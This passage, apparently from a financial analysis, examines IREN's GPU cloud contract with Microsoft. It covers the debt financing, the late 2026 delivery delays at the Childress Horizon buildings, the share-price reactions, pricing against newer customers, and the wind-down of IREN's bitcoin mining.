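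Microsoft is most likely to cancel a late tranche when it can rent similar chips for less elsewhere, and IREN would then have to find a replacement customer in the same weak market. In a shortage, Microsoft has good reason to wait, and IREN could easily find another customer if Microsoft canceled anyway. The guarantee therefore costs IREN most in a slump, when IREN would also struggle to sell shares or new notes.

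The parent's exposure should shrink as IREN delivers each building, because Microsoft has few ways to terminate a tranche after accepting it. When IREN handed over Horizon 1 in August 2026, the other three buildings still accounted for $2.7 billion of the planned debt.

### "95 percent" funded at "around 3 percent"

IREN said in February that the chip debt and Microsoft's prepayment together covered 95 percent of GPU-related capital expenditure (capex). The two total $5.53 billion, which is about 95 percent of the $5.8 billion Dell order. In August IREN raised the figure to 96 percent.

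But this leaves out the buildings, which cost roughly $3 billion and without which Microsoft pays nothing. With the buildings included, the debt and the prepayment cover a little over 60 percent of the project, so IREN had to find the remaining $3.3 billion or so itself. The October and December convertible notes raised about that much before fees, though IREN had plenty of other uses for the money.

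On the February call, Daniel Roberts put the average interest rate at around 3 percent, including the interest-free prepayment, and said IREN had "essentially got the GPUs for next to nothing". At 6 percent, a year's interest on $3.6 billion of debt is $216 million, or 3.9 percent of the $5.53 billion in combined debt and prepayment. For the average to be 3 percent, the interest rate on the debt would have had to be about 4.6 percent.

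A fairer average would also count how long IREN keeps each sum. IREN starts repaying the debt early but holds the whole prepayment for the first two years of service, so the interest-free share grows and the average falls to between 3.5 and 3.7 percent, depending on the repayment schedule. That is still cheap, and Roberts had a good point when he told analysts to judge a contract by the financing it attracts as well as its hourly price. But "next to nothing" describes only the interest at best, because IREN still has to repay $3.6 billion and provide $1.93 billion of computing that Microsoft has already paid for.

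IREN's larger funding totals included money it had not yet received. In February it said it had secured more than $9.2 billion since the previous July, including some GPU leasing. About $5.5 billion of this was the chip debt and Microsoft's prepayment, most of which IREN could collect only as chips arrived and buildings neared delivery. It held $2.8 billion in cash at the end of January. In August it reported a combined $14 billion of cash, committed GPU financing and prepayments, but it still had a funding gap in November.

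### What Microsoft's credit is worth

In August 2026 IREN also borrowed $2.4 billion for GPUs at Mackenzie, its site in British Columbia, where it rents computing to customers without investment-grade ratings. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl led the deal, and the bond manager PIMCO took part. The debt consists of a $1.2 billion term loan and $1.2 billion of notes, both secured, and IREN can draw the money in stages as the equipment arrives (Blue Owl, 2026). IREN pays a fixed 9.0 percent, three percentage points more than on the Microsoft debt.

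Borrowing $3.6 billion at 9 percent instead of 6 percent would add $108 million in interest in the first year and about $350 million over five years of equal repayments, or about 11 cents per GPU-hour. The contract leaves only about 25 cents per GPU-hour for interest, overhead, tax and profit. Interest takes about 20 cents of that at 6 percent. At 9 percent it would take 31 cents, and IREN would lose money unless the chips were still worth something after the contract.

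Microsoft's credit probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Mackenzie lenders should charge more because they are taking more risk, funding 90 percent of the cost of the chips compared with 62 percent for the Microsoft lenders. The loans also have different terms. Webull, a trading platform, reported that the Mackenzie debt runs for two and a half years after IREN draws it. The chips lose less value over a shorter loan, but if much of the principal is due at the end, IREN may have to refinance it.

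Weaker customers have also had to offer IREN better terms. IREN said in August that recent customers were prepaying 45 to 55 percent of the cost of their GPUs, while Microsoft's prepayment covers about a third. If IREN also borrows 90 percent of the GPUs' cost, it can collect more than they cost and put the excess toward the data center. On the Microsoft contract, it had to pay for the buildings separately.

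The difference in price is much larger than the difference in interest. IREN said its recent three-year contracts brought in more than $20 million a year per MW of IT load, compared with $9.7 million from Microsoft. Across 200 MW, the difference would be an extra $2 billion a year. Much of the gap comes from the rise in prices during 2026, which IREN could not have counted on when it signed with Microsoft. The new contracts are also shorter, so IREN will have to find new customers for those chips sooner, at whatever the market price is then.

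## The first delivery and the delay to the rest (August to December 2026)

IREN delivered the first building, Horizon 1, in August 2026, and Microsoft accepted it that month. Dell had planned to start shipping chips in March, about five months earlier. IREN had expected to hand over the other three buildings between October and December. On 5 November it moved the handover to January 2027 and said it could slip to the end of February.

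### Horizon 1

NVIDIA tested the GB300 cluster in Horizon 1 and gave it Exemplar Cloud status. According to The Block, this status recognizes cloud providers that meet NVIDIA's performance and reliability standards for AI workloads. It is useful evidence that the cluster works, but NVIDIA is not a neutral judge, because it makes the chips and rents computing from IREN. Microsoft runs separate acceptance tests, which determine when billing starts.

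Daniel Roberts told analysts on 5 November that IREN took about 14 months to go from groundworks to a certified cluster, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. He compared this with the property firm JLL's industry benchmark of 18 months for a 50 MW data center without GPUs. That is fast, but IREN already had land and grid power at Childress, and it had budgeted about $2 million per MW to speed up the Horizon buildings. The 14-month figure also covers only one building, and the other three are late.

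IREN's AI revenue rose from $71 million in the June quarter to $200 million in the September quarter, with $135 million of that coming from cloud services and $65 million from leasing. Its operating capacity rose from 41 MW of IT load to 93 MW, and nearly all of the increase was Horizon 1. One Horizon building earns about $1.32 million a day, so the leasing revenue equals about 49 days of earnings from one building. That would fit a start in mid-August, and IREN probably books the Microsoft contract as a lease. If so, Horizon 1 brought in about half of the quarter's revenue growth, and other customers the rest. Horizon 1 would earn about $122 million in a full quarter.

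### How the delay became public

On 27 August IREN said it aimed to have $4 billion of contracted ARR running by 31 December (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay*). The three remaining Horizon buildings account for about $1.45 billion of that.

In late October, Microsoft reported results for July to September, its first fiscal quarter. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said capital expenditure had come to $45.2 billion because "some third-party capacity deliveries we expected in Q1 were delayed". It was the third earnings call on which she had raised the problem, according to now財經's Hong Kong report *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*. Moadel and now財經 describe $5 billion less spending than planned in the quarter, while ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) describes a $5 billion cut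 to the forecast for the year.

Hood named no supplier. On 4 November The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources as saying that IREN was one of the suppliers, and that delays at Childress had led Microsoft to put off spending planned for the September quarter. The sources didn't know how much of the $5 billion was IREN's. The timing is odd, because IREN delivered Horizon 1 within that quarter and its August schedule put the other buildings after the quarter ended. If the report is right, Microsoft had probably expected to spend on a second building by September. The schedule would then have slipped at least once before IREN announced any delay, though that wouldn't show who caused it.

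Bloomberg then reported that some senior Microsoft executives had "buyer's remorse" about neoclouds. Microsoft was watching projects at IREN, Nebius and Nscale more closely, leaving those it considered risky, and debating whether to sign new neocloud contracts. It had already left three Nscale projects, according to 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026). CNBC reported on 6 November that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on a few main suppliers while it built more of its own data centers, and Blanco (2026), in *Microsoft recorta neoclouds*, lists IREN among the neoclouds affected. Microsoft had also declined to renew a contract to rent AI computing from Oracle and had been switching off that capacity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026).

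IREN published its results after the market closed on 5 November. EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) reports that in the filing IREN blamed the delay on suppliers' timing and a design change requested by a customer. IREN didn't name the customer in the filing, but Roberts said on the call that followed that it was Microsoft.

### A network upgrade or a late project

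Roberts said that after taking delivery of Horizon 1, Microsoft asked IREN to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that the full 200 MW could serve the newest frontier models. He called the extra capital cost trivial, since it was for new cables, labor and a different installation method. IREN also said it would owe no penalties. Roberts presented the change as a favor to a good customer. He also gave analysts a progress report on each building.

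| Building | Status on 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Horizon 1 | Delivered in August |
| Horizon 2 | Built, with GPUs installed, racks powered and fiber laid; Dell was commissioning it |
| Horizon 3 | All GPUs on site and all three data halls powered |
| Horizon 4 | GPUs due within weeks |

A change to the cheap cabling that joins the first two tranches could plausibly delay three buildings, because under the contract IREN normally can't deliver the third and fourth tranches until the first two are running as one cluster. The claim about penalties also fits the contract, which gives IREN extra time for delays that Microsoft causes.

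But the upgrade doesn't explain the whole delay. Horizon 4 still had no complete set of GPUs eight weeks before the original deadline. If it took as long as Horizon 1 to get from first shipment to handover, it would be ready around April 2027. IREN should be faster the fourth time, but a December delivery would probably have been difficult even with the old network design. Roberts also said the new date depended on suppliers, and the contract excuses only some supply problems.

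Microsoft's request most likely explains only part of the delay. Horizon 2 seems to have been close to ready when Microsoft asked for the change, while Horizon 4 was probably running late anyway. If so, the request helped IREN by giving it a reason for the whole delay that carried no penalty.

The three delayed Horizon buildings would supply less than half of the ARR IREN still needs to reach its $4 billion target. IREN had $1 billion of ARR in operation at the end of September, and the buildings would add $1.45 billion from Microsoft. The remaining amount, about $1.5 billion, has to come from GPUs for other customers, so IREN could miss the target even if Microsoft accepts all three buildings in January.

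On 7 November EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reported that completion could take weeks or months longer. Its report of 4 December repeated the January and February dates and mentioned no further handover.

### What the delay costs

Each month of delay to all three buildings postpones about $121 million of revenue. IREN should collect that money later, because the contract's end dates move with the start dates. Meanwhile, it has to pay interest on the $2.7 billion of chip debt for the buildings, which comes to about $13.5 million a month once the debt is fully drawn.

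IREN needs much more cash in the meantime than the interest alone, because it has to pay Dell soon after the chips ship. The chips for Horizon 2 and 3, which were already on site on 5 November, cost about $2.9 billion, and the chip debt covers about $1.8 billion of that. If Microsoft's prepayments have moved back with the delivery dates, IREN has to find the other $1.1 billion itself for a few months. It could, since it held $5.8 billion in cash at the end of September, of which about $2.3 billion was restricted, mostly for GPU purchases.

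A smaller problem would come at the end of the contract. A five-year term starting in February 2027 would end in February 2032, two months after the fixed-rate chip notes fall due, so IREN would have to repay the last of those notes before collecting the last of Microsoft's payments.

The worst outcome would be cancellation of a late tranche, which would leave IREN with the chips and the parent company guaranteeing the debt on them. Outsiders can't tell how close a February delivery would come to allowing cancellation, because the contract's deadlines aren't public.

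### The share price and the $6 billion gap

On 5 November, before IREN announced the delay, its shares fell 17 percent to close at $18.03. At one point they were down nearly 19 percent, a 52-week low, according to International Business Times' *IREN Stock Crashes Nearly 19% to New Low* (2026). The next day, after IREN confirmed the delay and Roberts explained it, they rose 20 percent to $21.64, almost exactly their price two days earlier. Investors seem to have feared something worse than a two-month delay.

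Investors had other worries that week too. Gina Hinojosa, who had just won the race for governor of Texas, wanted an immediate moratorium on data centers in the state, and shares in AI companies were falling generally. Between 30 September and 6 November, IREN lost 47.1 percent, CoreWeave 46.7 percent and Nebius 45.1 percent, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Because IREN's competitors fell almost as far, the delay at Childress can't explain much of its fall.

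Analysts reacted more harshly than the market had on 6 November. The brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald cut its price target from $99 to $47, writing that the quarter "beat expectations on financial metrics but missed on timing expectations". *IREN Sinks 10% as Analyst Target Cuts Pile Up After Microsoft Delay* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs cut its target from $50 to $30 and JPMorgan from $65 to $55. Cantor and JPMorgan still recommended the shares, and Goldman stayed neutral. On 10 November the share price fell another 10 percent, to $19.34.

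Moadel argues that lenders had come to prefer landlords such as Cipher and TeraWulf to companies that buy their own GPUs. Share prices only partly support this. TeraWulf's shares fell just 23.2 percent over the same five weeks, but Cipher's fell 58.6 percent, more than IREN's.

The fall in IREN's share price matters because the company still needs to raise billions of dollars. In August it planned to spend $25 billion to $30 billion in fiscal 2027, according to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. By November it had spent about $5 billion and planned to spend another $15 billion, which was at least $5 billion less in total than it had planned in August. Roberts attributed the cut entirely to the state of financial markets and said IREN would not grow at any cost. IREN had funding for about $9 billion of the remaining $15 billion. Raising the other $6 billion by selling shares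 at $21.64 would create about 277 million new shares, compared with 154 million at the March price.

IREN said it could raise $12 billion to $15 billion without selling shares or convertible notes, mainly by borrowing against data centers, GPUs and customer contracts. Loans against Horizon 1 to 4 were among its top options. Anthony Lewis stressed that Microsoft's payments carry Microsoft's AAA credit rating. But Fitch rated IREN's existing chip debt A, five notches lower, presumably in part because IREN has to deliver the computing before Microsoft owes anything.

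The chip lenders already hold Microsoft's payments as collateral, so lenders against the buildings would probably rely on the internal rent of $312 million a year for repayment. Over five years, at 6 percent interest, that rent would repay a loan of about $1.3 billion, or roughly a fifth of the gap. The buildings cost around $3 billion, so IREN might be able to borrow more, but only from lenders willing to rely on whoever occupies them after Microsoft. Lenders will also want to see the buildings in service, so the delay may well postpone both this borrowing and the revenue.

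### What newer customers pay

IREN's newer contracts have much higher headline prices than Microsoft's $9.7 million per MW a year. In May 2026 NVIDIA signed a five-year, $3.4 billion contract for up to 60 MW, which works out to at least $11.3 million per MW a year. Lewis said five-year contracts signed in the September quarter averaged about $17 million, and three-year ones $19 million to $23 million. After the quarter ended, IREN signed another five-year contract at $22 million, with a prepayment covering 90 percent of the GPU cost. Short contracts were bringing in more than $40 million per MW a year.

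Cape Fear Advisors point out that the 90 percent is not comparable with the 20 percent in the Microsoft contract, because the first is a share of the cost of the chips and the second is a share of the contract's value. Microsoft's prepayment is 33 percent of the cost of the chips. To express the newer customer's prepayment as a share of revenue, they use an example Lewis gave on the call, in which a liquid-cooled MW costs $60 million, including $40 million for GPUs. A 90 percent prepayment on those GPUs would be $36 million, or about a third of five years' revenue at $22 million a year. The newer customer therefore pays roughly 1.6 years of fees in advance, compared with one year for Microsoft.

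The same example helps with the price per MW, because newer chips also cost more.

| Five-year contract | Yearly revenue per MW | GPU cost per MW | Yearly revenue per dollar of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $9.7 million | $29 million | 33 cents |
| Typical for the September quarter | $17 million | $40 million | 43 cents |
| Signed after the quarter | $22 million | $40 million | 55 cents |

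Relative to chip costs, the best new contract pays about two-thirds more than Microsoft's, rather than more than twice as much. This comparison is rough because the $40 million is IREN's illustrative figure, not the actual cost for either of the newer contracts.

The two figures may also use different measures of megawatts. IREN bases its newer figures on internal assumptions about power consumption. The $9.7 million is Microsoft's payments divided by the full 50 MW of each building, but the GPU racks in a building draw only about 36 MW. Dividing by that would give $13.6 million. IREN didn't name the customer paying $22 million or disclose that contract's total value or size, so outsiders can't compare the two figures on exactly the same basis.

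Even so, prices have clearly risen, so a cancellation would hurt IREN less. At $17 million per MW, a 50 MW building would earn about $850 million a year, compared with $483 million from Microsoft. IREN might end up with more revenue even after a gap between customers. Microsoft also has good reason to wait for its cheap GPUs, whatever its executives now think of neoclouds, unless prices fall before the buildings are ready.

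IREN also re-let some of its older H100 chips on multi-year contracts at twice their previous price. The first H100s it bought were by then about three years old, so this is an encouraging sign that the GB300s will still be worth something in 2031. But IREN ordered only 816 H100s in 2023 and early 2024, compared with 76,032 GPUs for Microsoft, and it re-let them during a shortage, when customers who couldn't get new chips would pay well for old ones. The GB300s will come off contract when they are about five years old, and nobody knows whether there will be a shortage then.

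### The end of bitcoin mining

Mining was still most of IREN's business when it signed with Microsoft. It brought in $232.9 million in the September 2025 quarter, while AI brought in $7.3 million, according to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. Mining revenue fell to $67 million in the June 2026 quarter and $28 million in the September quarter, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. Lewis said IREN was retiring its mining machines and aimed to largely finish by the end of December.

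AI revenue has so far only replaced the mining income IREN gave up. Total revenue in the September 2026 quarter was $228 million, slightly less than the $240 million a year earlier. IREN also wrote down assets by $638.8 million in fiscal 2026, more than the $578.2 million it earned from mining that year, according to The Energy Mag. Most of the write-downs were for older mining hardware, which IREN was removing to free up power connections and buildings for AI. The write-downs required no new cash, because IREN had already spent the money.

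As a bitcoin miner, IREN didn't depend on any particular customer, but it now depends heavily on Microsoft. In November, its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, was $20.3 billion. Microsoft accounted for $9.6 billion of that, or 47 percent, and NVIDIA for another 17 percent. Microsoft's share will shrink if IREN keeps signing other customers, but three-quarters of the Microsoft contract still depends on buildings that IREN has yet to deliver.
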